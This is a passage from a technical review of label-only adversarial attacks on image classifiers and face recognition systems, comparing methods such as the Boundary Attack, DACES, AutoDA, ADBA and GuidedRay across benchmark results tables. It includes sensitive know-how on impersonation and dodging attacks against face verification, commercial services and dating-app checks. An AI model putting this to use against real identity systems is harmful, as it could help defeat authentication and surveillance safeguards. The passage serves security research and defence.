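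The Boundary Attack's MSE in this test was 7.0 × 10⁻⁴, so even the stripped-down version did better. This is probably because the stripped-down version uses only one query per proposal and its pull can grow faster than the Boundary Attack's default step sizes.

The 15 × 15 grid proved too coarse, presumably because such broad patches can't reproduce the patterns that fool the model with the smallest change to the image.

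The advantage extends beyond faces. On 100 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, the untargeted evolutionary attack reached an average MSE of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 queries, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻³ for the Boundary Attack, so it was about five times as close to the original in Euclidean distance. After 100,000 queries, it was about twice as close in the untargeted test and almost three times as close in the targeted test. As with the other priors, the untargeted lead narrows as the walks converge.

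### DACES: a whole population

The 2019 attack uses one offspring per generation, which is the least informative form of CMA-ES. DACES, the attack in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Hoos and Münz, 2026), draws 23 offspring per generation and ranks them by their distance from the original, plus a large penalty for any that isn't adversarial. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards a weighted average of the best ones. Like the 2019 attack, it learns only the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

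The paper presents this as the first test of the original CMA-ES using only labels. *EvolBA* (2024) had already based a label-only attack on CMA-ES, but it changed how the centre and step size move. The claim therefore holds only if "original" is read narrowly.

Unlike the Boundary Attack, DACES starts with its distribution centred on the original image. This keeps perturbations small, but the first offspring are often all classified correctly. They then all receive the same penalty, so selection would favour those nearest the original and pull the search away from the boundary. To prevent this, the starting search keeps the centre fixed and multiplies the size of the noise by about 1.5 in each generation until some offspring are adversarial. The paper says that one is enough, but its threshold of 95% correctly classified offspring requires two out of 23. On ResNet-50, the first adversarial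 image always appeared within three generations.

Classifying all 23 offspring in every generation would use 30,000 queries in about 1,300 generations. But the distance part of the ranking needs no queries, so DACES queries only the offspring whose labels are likely to affect the result.

1. While the population is well inside the adversarial region, it queries only the offspring closest to the original and assumes that the rest are adversarial too.
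2. Once that offspring has been on the wrong side of the boundary, it queries about the best 30% of the population, which carry most of the weight in the average.
3. When about three quarters of those are on the wrong side, it queries everyone. It can later return to the second stage but not to the first.

In the version with bilinear enlargement, 62% of generations were in the second stage and 38% in the third. The rule increased the number of generations allowed per image by 80%, from 1,428 to about 2,575. Removing the rule hurt the attack more than removing any other component.

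DACES draws its noise on a very coarse grid and works best when each grid value fills a square block of pixels, which Duwe and colleagues call nearest-neighbour interpolation. An automatic tuning program chose blocks of 14 × 14 pixels, which leaves 768 dimensions for a 224 × 224 image. This grid is far coarser than the one Dong's team chose for faces, but the tuning rewarded progress throughout the run, which favours settings that make fast early progress.

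### How DACES compares

Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained, and four CIFAR-100 networks, using 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but 100 classes. The competing attacks were HopSkipJump, CGBA, the 2019 evolutionary attack, and the Triangle Attack, which searches for a closer adversarial image by adjusting the angles of a triangle whose corners are the original image, the current image and the next candidate.

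The main score is the area under the curve of distance against queries, so it reflects early progress as well as the final result. Lower is better in every column.

| Attack | ImageNet, area | ImageNet, distance at 1,000 queries | ImageNet, distance at 30,000 queries | CIFAR-100, area | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 146,325 | 20.1 | 1.58 | 40,819 | 25 |
| HopSkipJump | 186,050 | 22.0 | 2.67 | 36,100 | not run on a GPU |
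| 2019 evolutionary attack | 255,207 | 42.0 | 1.76 | 90,818 | 301 |
| Triangle Attack | 257,215 | 8.9 | 5.46 | 85,331 | 126 |
| CGBA | 303,547 | 19.7 | 3.77 | 32,021 | 75 |

The distances are median L2 distances, averaged over the networks. DACES has the best ImageNet average, but the 2019 attack comes close to it after 30,000 queries and beats it on VGG-16, with a distance of 1.07 against 1.45. The 2019 attack's poor area score comes mostly from starting at random noise, so DACES improves on it mainly by starting from a better point. On Caltech101, a smaller photograph collection, the 2019 attack beat all the others from about 9,000 queries onwards.

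No attack was best on every network at every query budget. The Triangle Attack led on the ordinary ResNets up to about 3,000 queries, and DACES led after that. CGBA was best on the vision transformer at every budget and on VGG-16 from 2,000 queries, but it came last on both ordinary ResNets. The researchers suspect that the curvature of the networks' boundaries explains this. It may also be because they ran only CGBA's variant for strongly curved boundaries, since the standard version failed in most cases. Reza and colleagues designed the standard version for untargeted attacks, so its failure suggests a problem in the test setup.

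In the paper's own results, DACES came third on CIFAR-100 by average area, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although the abstract claims the best average performance on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. HopSkipJump was clearly best on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks. CIFAR-100 images have only 3,072 values, so DACES searched without a grid and lost one of its main advantages.

The comparison also favours DACES because an automatic search tuned its settings to optimise the area score, while the rivals ran with their published settings. However, an untuned version of DACES did about as well after 10,000 queries, and the tuned version also had the best area score on the two adversarially trained ResNets, which don't appear to have been part of the tuning.

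To measure what DACES adds to the existing methods, Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. On ImageNet the average was 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it. About two thirds of that difference comes from one network, the adversarially trained ResNet-101. On CIFAR-100, DACES made almost no difference.

### Running time and limits

DACES is fast because a GPU can classify a batch of offspring at once, whereas the 2019 attack must have each candidate classified before drawing the next. On ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds per image, a third of CGBA's time and a twelfth of the 2019 attack's. HopSkipJump's code ran only on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 4,332 for DACES.

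On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA took about the same time on average (23.6 and 23.8 seconds), though CGBA was faster on three of the four networks. These times matter most to someone testing their own network, because with a remote service, the response time and any limit on parallel requests would usually affect the total time more than the attacker's own computing.

DACES covers only untargeted attacks and only the L2 distance. A targeted version would need a different starting point, because adding more and more random noise to a photograph eventually produces some wrong label but rarely one particular label out of 1,000. The 2019 attack avoids this problem because it can start from a picture of the target.

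## How vulnerable are face recognition systems to label-only attacks?

Dong and colleagues designed the evolutionary attack for face recognition because most deployed systems give users only a decision. *QEBA* describes the same situation on phones, where the face recognition service may give app developers a score, but the person logging in learns only whether the login worked.

### How a face recognition system decides

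A face recognition network turns a photograph into a feature vector, typically a list of 128 to 1,024 numbers. In training, it learns to give photographs of one person vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and to keep different people's vectors apart. SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, the three models in the 2019 tests, differ in how their training widens the angle between people. To compare two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the system computes the cosine similarity of their vectors:

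$$\cos(x_1, x_2) = \frac{f(x_1) \cdot f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\| \, \|f(x_2)\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. If it exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

The threshold sets the false match rate, the share of pairs of strangers that the system wrongly accepts. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) puts the loosest threshold in common use at an angle of about 70 degrees, a cosine of 0.34. High-security systems use stricter thresholds. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one ArcFace network reaches a false match rate of one in a million at a cosine of 0.54, or 57 degrees.

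Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification compares a face with one stored photograph and returns yes or no, as when a phone checks whether its owner is unlocking it. Identification compares a face with a gallery of many people and returns the closest match.

### Dodging and impersonation

Dong and colleagues note that dodging, where the system fails to recognise someone, could protect people from excessive surveillance, while impersonating a particular person could let an attacker get past a login.

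In identification, dodging is an untargeted attack and impersonation is a targeted one. A verification system answers only yes or no, so dodging means changing a yes to a no, and impersonation means the reverse. The Boundary Attack and its relatives need only this answer to each query, not the stored photograph, its feature vector or the threshold. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) formalizes this as a model in which the stored photograph stays on the server and the attacker can change only the image they submit.

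Like any targeted walk, impersonation has to start from an image that the system already accepts as the target, in practice a photograph of that person. This photograph can be different from the stored one. When Dong and colleagues used a different photograph, the final MSE on each model was about the same. On ArcFace, for example, it was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the stored photograph.

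This requirement limits the attack's usefulness, because someone who can upload an accepted photograph of the target has already passed the check. The walk only makes the accepted image look like somebody else, which matters if a person also inspects the image, such as a clerk who compares an application photo with the applicant.

### The 2019 experiments

Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and on the much larger MegaFace. For verification, they took 500 pairs showing the same person from each collection to test dodging, and 500 pairs showing different people to test impersonation. For identification, they built a gallery of 500 people from each collection and attacked a second photograph of every person in it. The models recognised all these images correctly before the attack. The table shows dodging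 in verification on SphereFace with the LFW images.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, MSE | Grey levels per pixel value | Evolutionary attack, MSE | Grey levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 39 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 5,000 | 9.3 × 10⁻³ | 25 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

After 5,000 queries, the evolutionary attack's MSE is about a hundred times smaller than the Boundary Attack's, so its perturbation is about ten times shorter. After 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's perturbation is only 21% longer, and both attacks' changes are too small to see. The evolutionary attack's advantage is therefore mostly speed, and the Boundary Attack might have closed more of the gap with further queries.

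The same holds for the other models and tasks. These are the MSEs on LFW after 100,000 queries, in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Task and model | Dodging, Boundary Attack | Dodging, evolutionary | Impersonation, Boundary Attack | Impersonation, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, SphereFace | 19 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Verification, CosFace | 16 | 11 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Verification, ArcFace | 23 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
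| Identification, SphereFace | 14 | 9.9 | 36 | 23 |
| Identification, CosFace | 12 | 7.5 | 23 | 15 |
| Identification, ArcFace | 23 | 16 | 38 | 26 |

Impersonation takes a larger perturbation than dodging in identification but not in verification, probably because the gallery used for identification also contains the person in the original image. To pass as the target in identification, the altered image has to match the target's entry more closely than that person's own, whereas in verification it only has to cross the threshold for a match.

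A stricter threshold should make impersonation harder and dodging easier. If strangers' vectors are about 90 degrees apart, an impersonator has to turn the vector about 20 degrees to reach a 70-degree threshold and 33 degrees to reach the one-in-a-million threshold. Dong and colleagues didn't vary the threshold, so their results don't show how much a high-security setting protects against a label-only attack.

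On MegaFace, the evolutionary attack again did best in every setting, though in verification its final perturbations were 6% to 20% longer than on LFW. Even in the LFW verification test where it did worst, its MSE after 100,000 queries was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a root-mean-square change of about 2.7 grey levels.

Dong and colleagues also ran the gradient-based attack PGD on CosFace. Its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those their own attack found, so PGD had missed the smallest ones.

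The claim that 2,000 queries are enough for an adversarial face that looks the same as the original rests on two example images. It is probably a little optimistic for a typical face, because in dodging attacks on ArcFace the average change was still about 13 grey levels after 1,000 queries and 3 after 5,000.

### The test on Tencent's service

Dong and colleagues then attacked the face verification service on Tencent's AI Open Platform. They chose ten LFW pairs of different people and used up to 10,000 queries per pair to try to make one person's photograph pass as the other person. The average MSE was 2.54 × 10⁻³ for the evolutionary attack and 1.63 × 10⁻² for the Boundary Attack, which correspond to about 13 and 33 grey levels. A third attack, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, did about as badly as the Boundary Attack, and a fourth produced no adversarial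 images.

The service returned a similarity score rather than a decision, so Dong and colleagues set a threshold of 90 themselves and let the attacks see only whether the score was above it. They therefore simulated the label-only condition, although the model was real and unknown to them.

The perturbations were far larger than on the open models, where impersonation with the same number of queries took between 1.0 and 1.6 grey levels. A threshold of 90 may be strict for this service, and the service may also resize or compress the images it receives. The test used only ten pairs and one threshold, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that the attack works on an unknown commercial model, but a change of 13 grey levels is usually visible on smooth skin.

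*QEBA* used the same kind of simulation on Face++, another commercial service, with a threshold of 50% confidence and one pair of photographs, of a man and a woman. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJump's image still showed two pairs of eyes, while the images from *QEBA*'s own versions were noticeably closer to the original. In a test on Microsoft's Azure face detector, the attack started from a picture of a cat and moved towards a woman's portrait while the service still detected no face. HopSkipJump's faces had the shapes of cat ears behind them.

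### Later label-only attacks

Byun and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks waste queries on the background, which contains little information about the person's identity. Their method, GADA, fits a three-dimensional model to the face and searches for the perturbation on the model's flattened surface. It also stores the perturbation from every finished attack. To attack a new face, it projects the stored perturbation of the most similar person onto that face and strengthens it until the system gives the wrong answer.

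The tests of GADA used 500 LFW pairs and a ResNet-50 version of ArcFace. For dodging, the evolutionary attack needed an average of 6,445 queries to reach an L2 distance of 2, which is about 2.6 grey levels if spread evenly over the whole image. Searching only on the face reduced this to 4,697, and reusing old perturbations reduced it further to 4,275. For impersonation, where GADA doesn't reuse perturbations, the average fell from 7,323 to 6,277. GADA helped most early in the search. After 1,000 queries, the full method's dodging perturbation was less than half the size of the evolutionary attack's, but after 10,000 it was only 17% smaller.

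Another approach visibly replaces a small area of the image. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) pastes part of another face onto the original and uses yes-or-no answers to shrink and move the patch. It fooled ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet on every pair. For impersonation, the size of the patch is more informative than the success rate, because a patch that covered the whole face would always succeed. On LFW, impersonation patches covered an average of 11% to 12% of the image after about 1,000 queries, roughly the area of a square a third as wide as the picture. The strongest rival label-only attack succeeded on 53% of the ArcFace pairs and used about 27,000 queries.

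Face recognition also seems easier to attack than object recognition. In *QEBA*'s tests, one version of the attack brought the MSE below 10⁻⁴ within 5,000 queries on 96% of images for a network that distinguishes 100 celebrities, but on only 8% for an ImageNet network. The paper attributes the difference to the celebrity network having fewer classes.

### From image files to cameras

All of these attacks send image files straight to the model. A real system photographs the face, then cleans up, aligns and rescales the image before passing it to the network. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that faint changes spread over a whole image are hard to print and photograph accurately, and that an attacker can't alter the background that the camera records. The random walks end with a change of one grey level, which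 is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed.

Physical attackers therefore use strong, local patterns on glasses, hats, stickers or masks, or project light onto the face. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 such studies from 2016 to 2024. Attackers without access to the model usually computed the pattern on a surrogate model, and only three studies reported how many queries they sent to the target. Most tests took place in laboratories. Four used complete systems, including face unlocking on phones such as the iPhone 11 and Samsung Galaxy S10, and the payment app Alipay.

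In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) had ten people wear a printed forehead patch while walking towards a camera. They had found the pattern with about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, which returned similarity scores and not just labels. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which was not used in the search, did so in 92% to 99%. Some of FaceNet's errors probably had little to do with the pattern, because pasting a stranger's forehead onto the image fooled it on 68% of LFW pairs in a digital test. ArcFace still recognised the wearer in more than a quarter of the frames, which would be enough for a system that needs only one correct match.

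*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates dodging attacks on commercial services and a real face recognition camera, using a patch displayed on a smartphone screen. The patches come from surrogate models, so the attack involves no random walk on the target.

### How much a score would add

Attackers who can see a similarity score need far fewer queries and no photograph of the target. The method in *Breaking High Confidence* submits 100 synthetic faces whose feature vectors are roughly perpendicular to each other. Each score gives an approximate linear equation for the target's vector, and solving the equations together gives an estimate of that vector, which another network turns into a face. Against Amazon's Rekognition service, this worked on 92.8% of LFW targets at a threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The method also needs a one-off calibration that compares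 all 4,950 pairs of the 100 faces.

This attack would fail if the system answered only yes or no. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the system would reject all 100 strangers' faces about 90% of the time, and at one in a million almost always. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), whose method reconstructs faces from about 40,000 scores, also lists binary feedback among the conditions the method can't handle. Hiding scores therefore protects a face recognition system more than an ordinary image classifier, because it also keeps the attacker from using scores to find a starting image. Hiding scores doesn't help if photographs of the target are easy to find online.

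Hiding the score is the straightforward defence, but two papers from Kim's university raise doubts about it. *Breaking High Confidence* points out that insiders could still read the raw scores, and *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* argues that European rules on explaining automated decisions may require the scores to be available.

The 2025 paper also shows how an attacker can get around a limit on attempts. The researchers used Amazon's service to turn selfies into profile pictures that looked like other people, in some cases of a different gender. They uploaded these to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder and passed the apps' live face checks with their own faces. Bumble and Badoo publicly use Amazon's face recognition, so the researchers could do all their querying through Amazon and submit only the finished picture to each app. A label-only attacker could in principle do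 the same, but has no reason to rely on labels alone if the provider sells scores.

### Phones and border gates

Random-walk attacks are poorly suited to phone face unlock. For impersonation, the starting image would already unlock the phone, so the attacker would have no reason to refine it. The attacker would also run out of attempts. The evolutionary attack aims for one success in five proposals, so reaching an L2 distance of 2 on ArcFace would mean several thousand rejections. If a phone asked for a passcode after five failures in a row, the first five proposals would trigger this about a third of the time.

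An attacker may also have to pass a liveness check, which tries to tell a real face from a print or a screen. If the phone only reports failure, the attacker can't tell whether the face didn't match or didn't look alive. Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023), in *AdvGen*, trained an image generator to anticipate the effects of printing and replaying a picture, and its images still fooled liveness detectors up to 82% of the time in physical tests. But that attack doesn't search using labels, and none of the label-only studies above included a liveness check.

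Passers-by can't see whether a surveillance camera has recognised them. An attacker trying to evade one therefore can't run a label-only attack on it directly, and has to prepare the adversarial pattern on another model.

A border gate typically compares a traveller's live face with the photograph in the passport, and the photograph is the more natural target. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) lists automated border control among the uses of face recognition and treats altered image files and physical disguises as separate kinds of attack. A passport attack would combine the two, because the altered photograph would have to survive printing, scanning or compression and still match a live face recorded under the gate's own lighting. An attacker might prepare the photograph by querying a copy of the gate's software elsewhere and then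 use it once at the gate, but none of these studies has tried this with a label-only attack.

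## How far have later methods cut the number of queries?

The priors and learned variances described so far came from researchers' ideas about where to aim the noise. In *AutoDA* (2022), first released as *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Fu, Dong and colleagues had a computer search for the aiming rule instead.

### A search through 125 billion programs

AutoDA keeps the loop of the Boundary Attack. Fu and colleagues noticed that the code of the Boundary Attack differs from that of the evolutionary attack mainly in one short function without loops, which computes the next proposal from the original image, the current adversarial image and a vector of random noise. AutoDA searches only for new versions of this function, written in a tiny programming language with ten operations on numbers and vectors, such as adding two vectors or taking a dot product.

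It writes the programs at random, but it avoids statements whose results are never used and starts every program with the distance and direction between the current image and the original already computed. Two filters then discard bad programs before they use any queries. The input check rejects programs that ignore any of the three inputs, and the distance test rejects programs whose proposals don't come closer to the original.

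Over 50 runs, the search generated about 125 billion programs. The input check removed 45.475% of them and the distance test removed 54.497%, which left 0.028%, or about 35 million. Of the programs that used all three inputs, only about one in 2,000 moved the image closer. This is unsurprising, because a random combination of vectors in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to point toward the original.

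The surviving programs attacked a small network that distinguishes only two CIFAR-10 classes and can classify more than 60,000 images per second on one graphics card. Each program first ran for 100 steps, and the best program of each batch then ran for 10,000. The score was the final distance from the original image divided by the starting distance. The 50 runs used up to 25 billion queries, which would take one card about five days.

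The best program of each run cut the distance to 1.8% of its starting value on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points across runs. The overall winner has 10 operations and the runner-up 13, compared with 20 for the Boundary Attack's function. The winner and the Boundary Attack both use the distance and direction to the original image, add random noise, and move the image toward the original. These similarities are largely built into the search. For example, a program that didn't move the image toward the original would fail the distance test.

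Fu and colleagues then ran the two best programs on eight larger networks with up to 20,000 queries per image. Both were much stronger than the Boundary Attack. They also converged faster than the best human-designed attacks up to about 7,000 queries, but ended with slightly larger perturbations than Sign-OPT, an attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. In the final paper, Fu and colleagues describe the programs' performance as comparable to the best human designs.

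From this, Fu and colleagues infer that the human designs are close to optimal within their search space. The evidence for that is modest, because ten statements with ten possible operations each, and several possible inputs for each operation, allow far more than 125 billion programs, so a random search tests only a small sample. The template also excludes any attack that collects many labels before it moves, as Sign-OPT does. The agreement between the 50 runs still suggests that any better rule of this length is rare.

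### A language model writes the candidates

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random program generator with a language model, GPT-3.5. The prompt contains a description of the three inputs and an adjustable step size, and an instruction to write Python-style code that produces the next image. The method keeps the best programs, uses GPT-3.5 to combine pairs of them or change one slightly, and repeats this for 20 generations of ten programs.

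A program's score was the mean L2 distance it reached within 8,000 queries when attacking one ResNet-18 on the first eight CIFAR-10 test images. If every program ran once, the whole search took about 13 million queries, roughly 1/2,000 of the number AutoDA used. Guo and colleagues estimated the human effort at one to two days, compared with one to two months for a search like AutoDA, which needs its own programming language and test system.

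They tested the winner on 1,000 images from the same collection and counted a run as successful if it ended within an L2 distance of 0.5.

| Attack | Mean distance, 2,500 queries | Mean distance, 5,000 | Mean distance, 10,000 | Success, 2,500 | Success, 5,000 | Success, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
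| L-AutoDA's best program | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

The evolved program had the shortest mean distance at every stage, but at 2,500 queries it had not brought any image within the distance limit. It moves all images closer to their originals at about the same pace, so nearly all of them were about 1.5 away at that point. The Boundary Attack's distances varied nearly ten times as much, and its best runs were already within the limit.

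The winning program is short enough to analyse. Let $v$ be the vector from the current image $x'$ to the original, $n$ the random noise, $s$ the step size, and $m$ the longer of the lengths of $v$ and $n$. The next proposal is

$$x' + s\left(v + \frac{v}{m}\right) + s\left(n + \frac{s\,n}{m}\right)$$

On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 55, which is more than the distance to the original, so $m$ is about 55. The term $v/m$ then adds less than 2% to the pull, and the last term is even smaller. Without these two terms, the program is $x' + s\,v + s\,n$, which is an inward pull plus noise with the same multiplier.

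This is the evolutionary attack of Dong and colleagues without its coarse grid or learned variances. The pull is proportional to the remaining distance but the noise isn't, so the steps become flatter as the image gets closer. The noise is about 5.5 times as long as the pull at a distance of 10, and about 160 times as long at 0.35. This probably helps late in the run, because on a flat boundary the best inward step also shrinks faster than the best sideways step as the distance shrinks.

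The step size $s$ follows a rule that Guo and colleagues took from AutoDA. The rule tracks the running success rate over roughly the last 20 proposals and adjusts $s$ to bring that rate close to 25%. During a long run of failures, $s$ shrinks by about 7% per query, and during a long run of successes it grows by about 4%. By the flat-boundary calculation, a walk that accepts 25% of its proposals is about a third slower than one that accepts the ideal 12%, so a lower target may make the attack faster.

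L-AutoDA's results are weaker evidence than AutoDA's, which came from eight networks not used in the search. Its program was tested only on the network it evolved on, and it did best at around the number of queries used to select it. HopSkipJump also did suspiciously badly in this comparison, given that it was one of the two best attacks in Duwe and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests.

### Two rivals to the random walk

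HopSkipJump and related attacks, including CGBA, estimate the slope of the boundary before they move. In HopSkipJump, the attacker makes a batch of copies of an image on the boundary, adds a different small random change to each, and sends them to the model. The attacker then averages the changes, reversing the sign of those whose copies weren't adversarial. The average points roughly straight into the adversarial region. The attacker takes one large step that way, uses binary search to return to the boundary along the line to the original, and repeats with a larger batch. The estimate uses non-adversarial copies as much as adversarial ones, whereas a random walk discards most of the information from a rejected proposal.

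The other approach looks for the direction in which the original image has to move the shortest distance before its label changes, and finds the distance in each direction by binary search. Sign-OPT changes the direction gradually. RayS considers only directions in which every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount, so it only has to choose a plus or a minus for each value. It begins with all pluses, flips the signs of large blocks of values, keeps a flip if it shortens the distance, and moves on to smaller blocks. RayS suits the L∞ measure of perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

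### Untargeted attacks in a few hundred queries

RayS uses about ten queries for each binary search. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBA* that the attacker only has to know which of two directions has the closer boundary, not the distance to either one. Their attack tries both directions at the same distance. If only one image fools the model, its direction has the closer boundary. If both fool it, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one.

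The best distance to try is the median of the plausible ones. Each direction then has an even chance of fooling the model, so a try separates the two directions half the time. A round therefore takes two tries on average, or four queries. The ADBA-md version estimates the median from measured boundary distances and needed between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round in practice. But each round shortens the distance a little less than in the simpler version, which always tries the midpoint, so ADBA-md needed up to 18% more rounds.

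Wang and colleagues tested attacks on six networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. The attacks were untargeted, could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range (about 13 grey levels), and were allowed 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

| Attack | ResNet-50, success | ResNet-50, mean queries | ResNet-50, median | ViT-B/32, success | ViT-B/32, mean queries | ViT-B/32, median |
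|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 | 30.8% | 3,499 | 1,969 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 | 18.8% | 997 | 422 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 | 98.8% | 1,005 | 414 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 | 98.8% | 768 | 221 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 | 99.8% | 652 | 202 |

Across the six networks, ADBA-md needed a mean of 42% to 65% as many queries as RayS. After 1,000 queries, it had fooled the networks on about 90% of the images.

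After 273 queries, the attack has finished about 80 rounds and flipped two blocks in each, so its perturbation consists of at most a few hundred large blocks, each lightening or darkening the image uniformly by up to 13 grey levels. Such blocks contain mostly low frequencies. RayS and ADBA therefore benefit from the same weakness as Perlin noise and the coarse grids, although neither paper describes its method as a frequency prior.

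### Targeted attacks in a few thousand

Block flipping fails when the attacker needs a particular wrong label, because flipped blocks, like random noise, rarely produce one. In a September 2026 comparison in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues), RayS did not reach the target class on any of 1,000 ImageNet photographs within 5,000 queries.

A photograph of the target class gives a better starting direction. GuidedRay compares it with the original and records only whether each value would have to rise or fall. Moving the original along this direction reached the target class at some distance in 10.1% of ImageNet cases, compared with 0.5% when the photograph came from another class. Because a single direction usually fails, GuidedRay makes many variations of the photograph by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise, and tests each resulting direction with one query.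 When one works, GuidedRay switches to the block flipping of RayS.

Yuan and colleagues gave each attack one target photograph per image, except RayS, which starts from the original image alone. They counted successes within 500 to 5,000 queries. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.03 of its range (about 8 grey levels) on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.2 (51 grey levels) on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 500 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 500 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
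|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 69.5% | 12.8% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay led at every number of queries, but its lead over HopSkipJump on ImageNet was only about five percentage points after 5,000 queries. Using more photographs of the target class helped far more, with 30 of them raising GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate from 40.2% to 77.4%.

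GuidedRay still runs a binary search for every block it flips, and ADBA reduced the number of queries that step needs. Combining the two methods looks straightforward and would probably save more queries.

### Adversarially trained models

Better query efficiency has helped little against networks trained on adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues repeated their targeted CIFAR-10 test on two such ResNet-50s, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness.

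| Attack | Ordinary, 500 queries | Ordinary, 5,000 | Adversarial training, 500 | Adversarial training, 5,000 | TRADES, 500 | TRADES, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 51.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Ten times as many queries raised HopSkipJump's success rate about fifteenfold on the ordinary network but hardly changed it on the adversarially trained ones. This would be expected if adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the images, because more queries help an attacker find the closest adversarial image but can't bring it any closer. A targeted gradient-based attack on the same images would show how many of the remaining 94% have no adversarial image within the allowed distance and how many GuidedRay missed.

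Untargeted attacks do better than targeted ones. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* reports that on a Wide ResNet hardened against L∞ perturbations, AutoDA's winning program succeeded on 57.4% of images after 20,000 queries with an L2 limit of 1.0. With a limit of 0.5, none of the seven attacks Fu and colleagues compared reached 40% on either of their two hardened CIFAR-10 networks. On L-AutoDA's undefended network, the plain Boundary Attack reached 65.5% with the same limit and 10,000 queries.

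These low rates aren't specific to label-only attacks, because an attacker with full access would also have failed on most images. The hardened CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* kept an average accuracy of 76% at the same limit when AutoAttack had access to their gradients.

### Why the numbers don't line up

The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries to converge on a ResNet-50, about 4,400 times ADBA's median of 273, but the two counts are not directly comparable. The Boundary Attack had by then reduced the change to far below one grey level, whereas ADBA stops as soon as the change falls to 13. The limits on the size of the change in recent tests differ almost as widely.

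| Test | Goal | Limit | In grey levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, ImageNet | any wrong label | L∞ of 0.05 | at most 13 |
| GuidedRay, ImageNet | a chosen label | L∞ of 0.2 | at most 51 |
| GuidedRay, CIFAR-10 | a chosen label | L∞ of 0.03 | at most 8 |
| AutoDA, ImageNet | any wrong label | MSE of 0.001, or half that distance | typically 8 or 4 |
| AutoDA, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | L2 of 1.0 or 0.5 | typically 4.6 or 2.3 |
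| L-AutoDA, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | L2 of 0.5 | typically 2.3 |

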